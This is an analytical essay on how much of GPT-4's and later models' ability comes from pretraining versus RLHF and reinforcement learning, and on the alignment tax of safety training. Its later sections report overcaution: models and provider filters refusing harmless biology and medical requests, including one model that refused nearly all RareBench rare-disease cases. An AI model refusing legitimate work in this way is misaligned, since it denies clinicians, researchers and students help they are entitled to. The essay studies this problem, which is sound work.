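The equal averages are good evidence that GPT-4's ability on multiple-choice exams came mainly from pretraining. In its launch post, OpenAI made the broader claim that the model's capabilities "seem to come primarily from the pre-training process", but cited only exam performance. That may be roughly right for GPT-4's knowledge, but it doesn't hold for post-training in general, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has since produced large gains in mathematics. Researchers still disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

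### What follows from the two averages

The argument is that GPT-4's performance on these exams came mainly from pretraining. The base model averaged 73.7% when it had worked examples to follow, so pretraining is enough to reach that level with a suitable prompt. The RLHF model averaged 74.0%, so this round of RLHF added nothing measurable to the average.

A comparison with GPT-3.5 supports this. OpenAI wrote that it applied the same RLHF process to both models, so a large gap between them should come mostly from pretraining. On the medical test MKSAP, the released GPT-3.5 scored 53% and GPT-4's base model scored 77.9%. On the Advanced Sommelier paper, the scores were 46% and 74.8%. A new pretraining run therefore added 25 to 29 points on these exams, while RLHF changed GPT-4's scores by only two or three points, lowering one and raising the other.

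Tests other than the exams also provide some evidence. OpenAI reported that the base model scored 86.4% on MMLU, a standard benchmark, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. Before training finished, OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. This suggests that programming ability grows fairly smoothly with the amount of pretraining.

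None of this covers all capabilities, because OpenAI's exam comparison left out written answers.

Equal scores before and after RLHF don't show that other kinds of post-training would also leave capabilities unchanged. OpenAI's RLHF rewarded responses that people preferred, and OpenAI did no specific training for the exams. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether post-training aimed at the exam subjects would raise scores.

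Dividing a score between training stages is also a problem, because every later stage needs pretraining. RLHF on an untrained network would achieve nothing, since the network would never write a sentence worth rewarding. A before-and-after comparison can measure how much a stage adds to the ones before it, and RLHF added close to zero to GPT-4's exam scores.

### Mathematics problems in the pretraining mix

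To improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning, OpenAI added data from the training sets of two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and GSM8K (school mathematics), to the general text used in pretraining. It held some of this data back, and the rest was a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 trained on.

The base model scored 92.0% on GSM8K's separate test questions. OpenAI advised treating this score as something between a true few-shot result and the result of training for that benchmark.

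Ai2 put mathematics problems into Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning, which is part of post-training, while OpenAI put some into GPT-4's pretraining. A model could learn much the same thing from them at either stage, but in a comparison of scores before and after post-training, the ability would appear to come from whichever stage included the problems. Their inclusion in pretraining could be one reason GPT-4's total on the six mathematics exams didn't change with RLHF, but it can't explain the results in medicine, history or wine.

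"Pretraining" can mean a stage of training or a way of learning skills from a huge amount of text that nobody selected to teach them. The exam scores are evidence about the training stage, but they don't show how much of GPT-4's mathematical ability came from ordinary web pages.

### TruthfulQA, where RLHF made a large difference

The two versions of GPT-4 scored very differently on one multiple-choice test, TruthfulQA. It pairs each question with false answers that are statistically appealing, such as common sayings. For example, when asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, a model that picks the most familiar wording will wrongly choose "You can't teach an old dog new tricks".

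OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model was only slightly better at this than GPT-3.5, but that the RLHF model was much better. In the system card, the safety document published with GPT-4, OpenAI reported accuracy of around 60%, compared with 30% for an unidentified earlier version.

To train GPT-4 to invent fewer facts, OpenAI used the model to find invented facts in responses and rewrite the responses without them. It then added the pairs of original and rewritten responses to the reward model's training data. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so familiarity with the test could explain part of the gain.

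A natural explanation is that RLHF changed GPT-4's default behaviour. The base model's training data surely included the fact that old dogs can learn, but the saying that they can't appeared more often, so next-token prediction favours the saying. RLHF would then have trained GPT-4 to prefer the true answer over the familiar one without teaching it any facts about dogs.

This explanation raises a problem for the exam comparison, though. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on TruthfulQA with a few-shot prompt, as it did to help the base model on the exams. If the base model could have picked the true answers, the worked examples didn't bring that ability out. In that case, few-shot prompts can miss much of what a base model can do, and 73.7% may understate its exam ability. If the base model couldn't have picked them, RLHF added a capability, and OpenAI's broadest statement about RLHF is wrong.

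The first possibility seems more likely to me, because TruthfulQA uses questions selected to mislead, while exam writers don't choose wrong options to mislead a language model. A few-shot prompt can work well on an economics exam and badly on TruthfulQA.

### Prime numbers

The difference between capability and behaviour became a subject of public argument in the summer of 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on several tasks, including judging whether a number is prime. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers tested were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

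Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that no evidence showed that it had lost capability. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version nearly always called a number prime, and the June version nearly always called it composite. On a test made up only of primes, a change in the model's default guess looks like a large loss of ability.

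Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. Accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. A model that gave the same answer every time would score 50%. The June version classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite.

The two teams used different composites, which may explain how a model that seemed only to guess scored 84% in March. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, a range in which about 95% of composites have such a factor. Their examples include 16,450, which is even. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must also have got about 70% of these easier composites right. It could apparently spot small factors, and it answered "prime" when there weren't any.

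Most of GPT-4's score depended on writing out its reasoning. Chen and colleagues asked both versions to think step by step, and the March version wrote 638 characters on average. The June version did not follow the instruction and averaged four characters, enough for little more than "No".

| GPT-4 version | Asked for an answer only | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 59.6% | 84.0% |
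| June 2023 | 51.0% | 51.1% |

The right-hand column compares a model that shows its working with one that doesn't, and that change in behaviour could produce most of the gap. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability. A direct test would find a prompt that gets the June version to write out its steps, then score it on the same 1,000 numbers. Without that test, it is fair to say that the paper gives "no evidence of capability degradation", but this doesn't prove that the capability survived.

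OpenAI's exam procedure guards against this problem because its few-shot prompt leads the model to write an explanation before it answers, even if the model has become terse by default.

Narayanan and Kapoor also gave a general reason to expect stable capabilities. They wrote that chatbots acquire capabilities in pretraining, which is so expensive that developers never repeat it for a given model, and that fine-tuning can "both elicit and suppress" those capabilities. This is close to OpenAI's claim about GPT-4, but Narayanan and Kapoor offered it as background, and the prime-number results don't test it.

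### How little does post-training need to change?

The best-known evidence for the strong claim comes from two 2023 projects, LIMA and URIAL. LIMA fine-tuned a base model on a small set of carefully chosen responses, without reinforcement learning. URIAL left the weights unchanged and put a few example exchanges in the prompt. In both, base models answered everyday requests much like models with far more post-training. If so little is enough, post-training may mostly teach a model which style to answer in.

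Both projects relied mainly on judgements of response quality. A model can win such a comparison by giving clearer and friendlier answers without being more capable, so the results are better evidence about how helpful the models are than about how well they solve difficult problems.

A related finding is that alignment changes only a few of the tokens a model would have written. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to mathematics in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open base model, by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. On 120 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the share of correct attempts rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

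In the next experiment, both models ran together. At each step, the program compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If they matched, it sampled the next token from the base model as usual. Otherwise, it used the trained model's most likely token. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

Reinforcement learning may have had a substantial effect even though it accounts for only 4% of the tokens. These responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices in each one, and every choice affects what the base model writes next. Similarly, a weak chess player who gets a master's advice on two moves out of fifty may play a far better game.

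Zhang and colleagues tried to get the same gain more cheaply:

| What they changed in the base model | Correct attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% |
| Started every response with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, plus the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Used the trained model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% |

Starting the base model's answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered about a third of the gain, which is a clear case of elicitation. The word presumably leads the base model into a more careful kind of solution.

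The rest was harder to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the word into the base model's responses at fixed points more than halved its accuracy. Most of the replacements in successful responses were ordinary wording changes. Training had improved the model's choice of what to write at particular points, and none of the simple rules Zhang and colleagues tried reproduced those choices.

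### Rewards for correct answers

OpenAI's later work challenges the claim that capabilities come from pretraining. In 2024 it released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 scored higher than its earlier model GPT-4o on several of the kinds of exam that GPT-4 had taken. But GPT-4o isn't o1's base model, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the reinforcement learning added.

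DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025, is a cleaner case. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on demonstrations, and the model became much better at mathematics. The model tries a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that end in a right answer more likely, so nobody has to write out reasoning for it to copy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the method as one that identifies and reinforces effective patterns of reasoning.

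Zhang and colleagues used this recipe on a small scale, and its effect was very different from that of GPT-4's RLHF. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 84.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 46.2% to 59.3% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. OpenAI's exam comparison was noisy, but an average gain of 13 points would almost certainly have been visible in it.

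Part of the improvement came with longer written reasoning. On AIME, the trained Qwen model wrote 6,504 tokens per response, and the base model wrote 3,248. OpenAI's exam procedure cut off every explanation at 512 tokens. A model that does better by reasoning at length would have little room to do so under that limit, so the same procedure might measure only a small gain from this kind of training too.

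These base models didn't have worked examples in their prompts, and better prompts would probably have raised their scores. The "Alright" result suggests how much one small change can help, but it doesn't explain most of the gain.

### What a base model can do in 256 attempts

The remaining dispute is whether the reinforcement learning created an ability or made an existing one reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to settle it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. They reasoned that if a base model solves a problem within a realistic number of attempts, it already had the ability to solve it.

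Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

In this invented example, training nearly quadruples the model's measured ability if it gets one attempt at each problem, but halves it if it gets 100. Both measurements are right, because the trained model solves one problem much more reliably and can no longer solve the other.

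Yue and colleagues found this crossing throughout their tests. They used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on six sets of math problems, and also tested programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher, in one case by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and passed them. On the Minerva problem set, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

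They also found that, during a training run, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 fell. A base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical ones. This comparison used only two problems, so it is weak support for the paper's claim that all the reasoning paths were already in the base model.

The most serious objection to pass@k is that a model can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses per problem would solve 23% of the problems, and 1,024 would solve 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. Of the six AIME problems they could judge for the base model, five had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where luck is less of a concern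 because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

For the exams GPT-4 took, pass@k would be useless. Ten blind guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time.

Yue and colleagues deliberately gave the base models no worked examples, although many of the models' responses were badly formatted or made no sense. Better prompts would probably have helped, which makes the base models' success more impressive. But a model that may need 256 attempts to solve a problem is still far from useful, because somebody has to pick out the right answer.

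Distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, had a different effect. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model however many attempts Yue and colleagues allowed. By their own measure, then, post-training can add ability that the base model lacked, though in this case the ability came from another model.

### The dispute in 2026

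Zhang and colleagues repeated the many-attempts comparison on their 120 AIME problems. The last row gives the results for the mixture in which the trained model supplies about 4% of the tokens.

| Qwen3-4B | 1 attempt | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Mixture of the two | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

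The first two rows fit Yue and colleagues' account, since the trained model's lead has disappeared by 256 attempts. The base model needs about four attempts to match the trained model's single one (its pass@4 is 20.8%). The trained model's responses are twice as long, so one response uses roughly half as many tokens as the base model's four attempts, and it removes the need to work out which of four answers is right. Leike measures a performance tax by this kind of comparison, and here the tax is negative.

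At 256 attempts, the mixture solved six percentage points more of the problems than the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was similar, but that interval just includes zero. The trained model's choices are therefore more useful than its own results at 256 attempts suggest, perhaps because the model has become too repetitive to make full use of them. Over 16 responses to a problem, the trained model produced about three different openings, while the base model produced almost 16. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that reinforcement learning creates reasoning paths the base model lacks.

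They also tested the simplest version of the opposite view, that reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely responses more likely. Power sampling does this without training. It draws whole responses with probabilities proportional to the fourth power of the base model's own, so likely responses become much more common. On MATH-500 this raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, far short of the trained model's 84.4%. On AIME it brought no consistent gain. The base model may have been able to produce all the useful responses, but they were not simply its most likely ones.

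Several papers argue that better training can extend a model's capabilities beyond those of its base model. *ProRL* (2025) argues for much longer reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems. It accepts pass@k as the test, meaning that a trained model's capacity has grown if it solves problems that the base model can't solve in the same large number of attempts.

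The paper also explains why ordinary training might fail this test. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and training favours the right ones over the wrong ones. Suppose the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and writes eight solutions per group. More than 99% of the time, all eight are wrong and training has no right solution to reinforce, so the model learns least from the problems that most need a new approach.

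*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves small skills on tasks the model can already solve, and that the model can then combine these skills into long chains of reasoning it couldn't manage before. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 90%. The chance of getting all ten right would rise from about 0.1% to 35%.

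| Steps in the problem | Before, one attempt | Before, 256 attempts | After, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 22% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 12% |

Whether a problem has 10 steps or 20, the model learns the same thing from training, which is to make fewer mistakes at each step. With 10 steps, the base model would sometimes find the answer in 256 attempts, so the improvement would look like greater reliability. With 20 steps, the base model would almost never find it, so the same improvement would look like a new ability.

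The numbers are only an illustration, because real steps aren't independent and models can notice and correct errors. But they give some reason to think that the two sides may partly be describing the same change on problems of different lengths. A base model that needs a million attempts to solve a problem technically has the ability, but no user would say it can solve the problem. In a test with 256 attempts, the researchers' budget determines where the line between having and lacking an ability falls.

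Pretraining matters on either account. A model that never gets a step right earns no reward for it, so reinforcement learning has to start from something the base model can already do at least occasionally. How much it can then improve the model depends on the rewards, the choice of problems and the length of training. GPT-4's exam scores contain no information about these.

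## What does the comparison leave out about safety training?

OpenAI's comparison can't show how much safety training reduced GPT-4's usefulness, because exam questions rarely cover the subjects that such training targets. For example, a model can learn to refuse every question about nerve agents and still get the same score on AP Chemistry.

OpenAI's procedure also gave the model little opportunity to refuse. If the RLHF model had declined to explain an answer, the program would still have added "The answer is therefore" and prompted the model for a letter. The prompt was also formatted as an answer key, which looks nothing like the requests for help that safety training prepares a model for.

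The comparison measures the effect of all of GPT-4's post-training together, so even a fall in the scores would have been hard to attribute to safety training. To isolate the effect of safety training, OpenAI would have needed another RLHF model trained without the safety reward.

### How OpenAI rewarded caution

After ordinary RLHF, OpenAI's models still sometimes gave advice on committing crimes, and they sometimes refused innocent requests or hedged too much. OpenAI thought that incomplete instructions to the contractors who ranked responses could cause such errors.

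A set of classifiers gave GPT-4 extra reward for refusing disallowed requests and answering acceptable ones. Each classifier was GPT-4 applying a rubric that people wrote to a response, sometimes with the prompt included. One rubric sorts responses into refusals in the right style, evasive or rambling refusals, disallowed content, and safe answers.

In OpenAI's example of the over-caution it wanted to remove, an early version of GPT-4 was asked where to find cheap cigarettes and answered that its programming did not allow it to help people obtain illegal or harmful products. A later version's answer expressed disapproval of smoking but suggested tobacco shops and duty-free shops.

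The finished GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and it followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. Neither figure measures how many harmless questions it still refused.

### Refusing, over-refusing and answering worse

Safety training can make a model less useful to its users in three ways. The model may refuse a dangerous request, as the developer intended. It may refuse a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one, which researchers call over-refusal. Or it may answer a harmless request less well than before, because the training impaired an ability it needed.

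Suppose a model answers 70% of harmless chemistry questions correctly before safety training. Afterwards it is just as accurate when it answers, but it refuses 10% of the questions. Its useful accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, falls to 0.9 × 70% = 63%. In general, a model that refuses a share r of questions and answers the rest with accuracy a has a useful accuracy of (1 − r)a.

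The model's exam score doesn't change, because exam questions don't trigger its refusals. The table compares this model with one that never refuses but has lost seven points of accuracy. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Harmless questions refused | Accuracy when it answers | Useful accuracy | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| After, with over-refusal | 10% | 70% | 63% | 70% |
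| After, with worse answers | 0% | 63% | 63% | 63% |

Both trained models are equally useful by this measure, but a comparison like OpenAI's would show a loss only in the one that gives worse answers. The two losses also hurt people differently, because a student knows to look elsewhere after a refusal but may believe a wrong answer.

The example assumes that the refused questions are no harder than the others. If the model refused only questions it would have got wrong, it would still get 700 out of 1,000 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered would rise to 78%, even though it had learned nothing. Leaving refusals out of the score can therefore overstate what a model knows, while counting them as errors can understate it.

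### Is an intended refusal a tax?

On a literal reading of Leike's definition, refusing harmful requests is an alignment tax. If capability X is writing attack software for strangers, the safety-trained model scores lower on X than the unaligned baseline, so the performance tax on X is positive. Counting it this way is reasonable if the worry is competition, since a customer who wants attack software will buy it from someone else.

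If every refusal counts toward the alignment tax, a developer could bring the tax to zero only with a model that no longer refused anything dangerous. It makes more sense to count intended refusals as a benefit of safety training, and only over-refusals and worse answers as the tax.

But the harm in a request often depends on who is asking. A security engineer and a thief can ask the same question about the same flaw in a bank's software. If the developer can't tell them apart and deliberately refuses both, the engineer still loses a useful tool. That loss is also part of the alignment tax. The developer can reduce it by checking who its users are and giving some of them more access, though the checks take work.

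### Harmless requests that look dangerous

The standard tests of over-refusal use safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer program. XSTest, from 2023, is a small set of hand-written prompts. OR-Bench, from 2024, is a much larger set written with the help of a language model, and it includes a subset of especially hard prompts.

Current models rarely fail XSTest. In August 2026, Jordan ran prompts from ten public collections through six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and counted a reply as a refusal only if two judge models agreed (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). Depending on the model, the refusal rate was 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest and 15% to 45% on FalseReject, a newer collection.

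These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the people who build such collections look for prompts that models refuse. The low rate on XSTest also doesn't prove that over-refusal is nearly solved, because developers have had three years to train against XSTest or similar prompts.

Jordan also separated refusals that the model wrote from requests that the provider's filter blocked. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. So most of the over-refusal on this test came from the filter, which a comparison of a model's weights before and after post-training would not measure.

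A low refusal rate can also mean that a model isn't cautious about anything. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives figures for two small open models before any additional safety training. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts than Qwen3-8B (0.8% against 2.0%), but it also complied with more harmful requests (58% against 26%).

Specialists can have harmless requests refused much more often than XSTest suggests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts at several levels of risk. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the benign ones 91.7% of the time, whereas Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the time across all levels. The benign level contained only 12 prompts, each run five times, so the rate for Opus 4.7 is imprecise, but sampling can't explain a gap this wide. Refusals also depended on how the prompts were framed, and one change of framing raised Amazon Nova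 Pro's overall refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests another kind of biological work, reasoning about laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of the 1,490 requests, while Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1% and scored zero on each of those. A model therefore has no single over-refusal rate in biology, because the rate varies with the subject and the wording as well as between models. None of the GPT-4 exams was designed to measure it.

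### Did GPT-4 answer worse?

Exams can in principle detect worse answers, and some outside evidence suggests that GPT-4's medical answers did get worse. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nori and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 on medical exams in 2023, found that safety tuning had lowered its accuracy by three to five points relative to its base model.

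That is close to the drop of about three points on MKSAP in OpenAI's own comparison, which makes a real loss in medicine more believable. It doesn't show that safety training caused the loss, since training for helpfulness could equally have caused it.

A better-known example comes from Sébastien Bubeck, who led a machine learning group at Microsoft Research and had access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), he described asking the model to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing pictures from code. He was fairly sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online. The drawing was abstract but had the horn, the tail and the other parts in place. In a talk about these experiments the same year, Bubeck said that the drawings improved as OpenAI continued training the model, then got worse once OpenAI started training it for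 safety.

Bubeck's remark about the unicorn drawings is one person's observation of one prompt, though people often repeat it as proof that safety training makes models less intelligent. A model that samples its output draws a different unicorn each time, and OpenAI may have changed more than the safety training between the versions he saw. A proper test would compare many drawings of many objects from two versions that differed only in safety training, rated by people who didn't know which version made each drawing.

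The anecdote could still be true despite the exam scores, because OpenAI compared the two models only on multiple-choice questions, and writing a hundred lines of drawing code is an open-ended task.

### Safety training after reasoning training

Researchers have since run the more direct experiment on open reasoning models. Anyone can train these models further, so researchers can add safety training alone and measure the difference.

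Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on an ordinary Qwen model, to refuse harmful requests, using five passes over 1,000 examples. In one version of the examples, the model gives a short, fixed thought before refusing; in the other, called SafeChain, it reasons at length first. The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, along with the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

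| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After training on short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After training on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training the model on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but halved its reasoning accuracy. Training it on SafeChain lowered accuracy by seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of harmful requests.

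Training on the short refusals lowered the score on GPQA, a multiple-choice test, by 23 points. A comparison like OpenAI's would almost certainly have shown a loss of that size across its exams. GPT-4's similar averages before and after RLHF are therefore decent evidence that its safety training didn't cause such a large loss in the subjects the exams covered.

The procedure was also much cruder than GPT-4's. Training on the short refusals took about ten minutes on eight processors. Every example showed a brief thought followed by a refusal, and no ordinary problems were included to maintain the model's mathematical ability. The model may have learned to think briefly about everything, which would be a change in default behaviour that a better prompt could partly reverse. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to distinguish this from damage to the ability itself.

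Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this sequence of training, but their results on two other models were less consistent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one point on GPQA after SafeChain, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost eight points and became no safer, with a harmful-answer rate of 29.5% before and 30.5% after. If reasoning and safety traded off at a fixed rate, LIMO's eight-point loss should have come with some gain in safety. The researchers suggested that SafeChain did less harm to the DeepSeek model because another DeepSeek model had written the examples, so the examples resembled what the model would have written itself.

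#### Smaller updates

Much of the loss turned out to depend on how the training changes the weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same short refusals on three smaller reasoning models, but with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a correction to add to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

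B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and r, the rank, is the width of B. The constant α scales the correction. With r = 1, the correction to a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million, and training can shift each matrix's output along only one direction.

Changing the weights in one direction was enough to make the models about as safe as full training did. They kept most of their reasoning ability, with slight drops in some cases and small gains in others. Earlier research had found that a few directions inside a model largely control whether it refuses a request. Full training had changed the weights in dozens of directions in most layers, and presumably most of those changes did nothing for safety.

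LoRA did not protect the model's abilities when Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried it on an ordinary instruction-following model instead of a reasoning model. Their explanation is that reasoning draws on many more independent directions than following instructions does, so a small disturbance affects it less. GPT-4 was not a reasoning model in this sense, so LoRA might not have helped it.

#### A level score with more refusals

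*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several other, later proposals, including freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says in its definition that safety training "will inevitably" cause the loss, and notes that earlier remedies had left a slight drawback.

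Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *SAVeR²* to have removed the tax altogether. Like the earlier methods that restrict the direction of each safety update, theirs removes part of the update, but only when that part would make reasoning worse. Suppose a model has only two weights, and reasoning improves in the direction (1, 0) and safety in the direction (−3, 4). The method drops the −3, which would make reasoning worse, and takes the step (0, 4).

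They tested it on three distilled DeepSeek models. Average accuracy on mathematics, programming and general knowledge went from 45.9% to 47.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 64.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 73.4% to 73.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The claim looks fair on these scores.

The exam comparison leaves out over-refusal, which can increase with safety training. In one test, a model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts from three collections before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Extra training on harmless prompts that look dangerous, taken from FalseReject, lowered the rate to 22.3%, still almost five times the original. Even with that training, the model refused 39% of FalseReject's test prompts.

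Sun and colleagues don't give the size of the model in that test, but its safety scores exactly match those of the 7-billion-parameter model and also match those of the version without the extra training. So the model whose general accuracy stayed within a point of its starting value was almost certainly the one that refused nearly half of the harmless prompts.

Sun and colleagues define the tax as a fall in reasoning performance, measured on harmless mathematics, programming and logic problems, so a model can refuse a great many innocent questions and still show no tax. OpenAI's average exam score for GPT-4 doesn't measure these refusals either. OpenAI trained against over-refusal from the start, which makes a large rise in such refusals less likely, but the exam scores can't confirm that.

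### Removing the knowledge

A model that refuses to answer a question may still have the knowledge to answer it. Unlearning goes further than training a model to refuse, by trying to remove hazardous knowledge from its weights. The usual test is WMDP, a 2024 benchmark of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. A successful method lowers the WMDP score towards chance without changing performance in other subjects.

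"The WMDP Benchmark" also proposed an unlearning method, which scrambles a model's internal response to hazardous text and trains the model to respond to other text as before. The method preserved general knowledge of biology and computer science fairly well, but it also removed knowledge closely related to the hazardous material, including introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

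Unlike over-refusal, this kind of loss shows up in a multiple-choice exam if the exam covers the affected subject. OpenAI's 28 exams include one on biology and none on computer security, and a loss in one subject would barely change the average.

Developers can also leave hazardous text out of pretraining. The base model then never learns the material, and it may also know less about related subjects such as virology. Comparing the base model with the final one would not reveal this loss, because both models have it.

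### The same model with different safeguards

In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Comparing their scores on the same questions would isolate the effect of safeguards better than OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after RLHF, because any difference beyond chance must come from the safeguards.

Outside tests of the more restricted models show how much safeguards can distort a score. The most detailed is by Okonkwo and colleagues, who gave Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, a range of biomedical tests and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers. MedQA's questions are in the style of the US medical licensing exam, PubMedQA's are about research abstracts, and MedXpertQA's are at the level of specialist board exams. The last column gives the best score among GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models,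 which refused almost nothing.

| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Score with refusals as errors | Score on answered questions | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA, text | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 54.6% |

Fable 5 refused more than one in six questions on MedQA, which is the same sort of test as MKSAP. This is the same problem as in the invented chemistry example, but with real refusals on an exam. Exams were a neutral test for GPT-4 because their questions didn't trigger refusals. A developer who repeated OpenAI's comparison on a 2026 model couldn't assume that exams would still be neutral.

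On MedQA, Fable 5 got 36 questions wrong and refused 222. Most of the refused questions were easy, since all three other models answered at least 179 of the same ones correctly. That makes the refusals look even less sensible, but it also complicates the claim that Fable 5 is at least as good as its rivals when it answers, because the other models' scores cover all 1,273 questions, including those Fable 5 refused. The published totals imply that GPT-5 must have scored between 95.1% and 99.2% on the questions Fable 5 answered, so Fable 5's 96.6% could be slightly better or clearly worse.

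The most damaging result for doctors came from RareBench, which gives a list of symptoms and asks for the ten most likely rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, many of them inherited metabolic disorders in children, and the other models refused none. When Okonkwo and colleagues tried a plainer prompt that didn't tell the model it was a clinical support system, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused.

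They couldn't determine the cause from outside. Anthropic's service returned most of the refusals with no text, which suggests that a filter acted before the model wrote anything. Anthropic says its biology filter is meant to prevent help with things like engineering viruses. If that filter was responsible, it was blocking a lot of ordinary medical requests. Anthropic's documentation said that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would take over blocked requests, but the service listed Fable 5 as the model on all 1,945 refusals.

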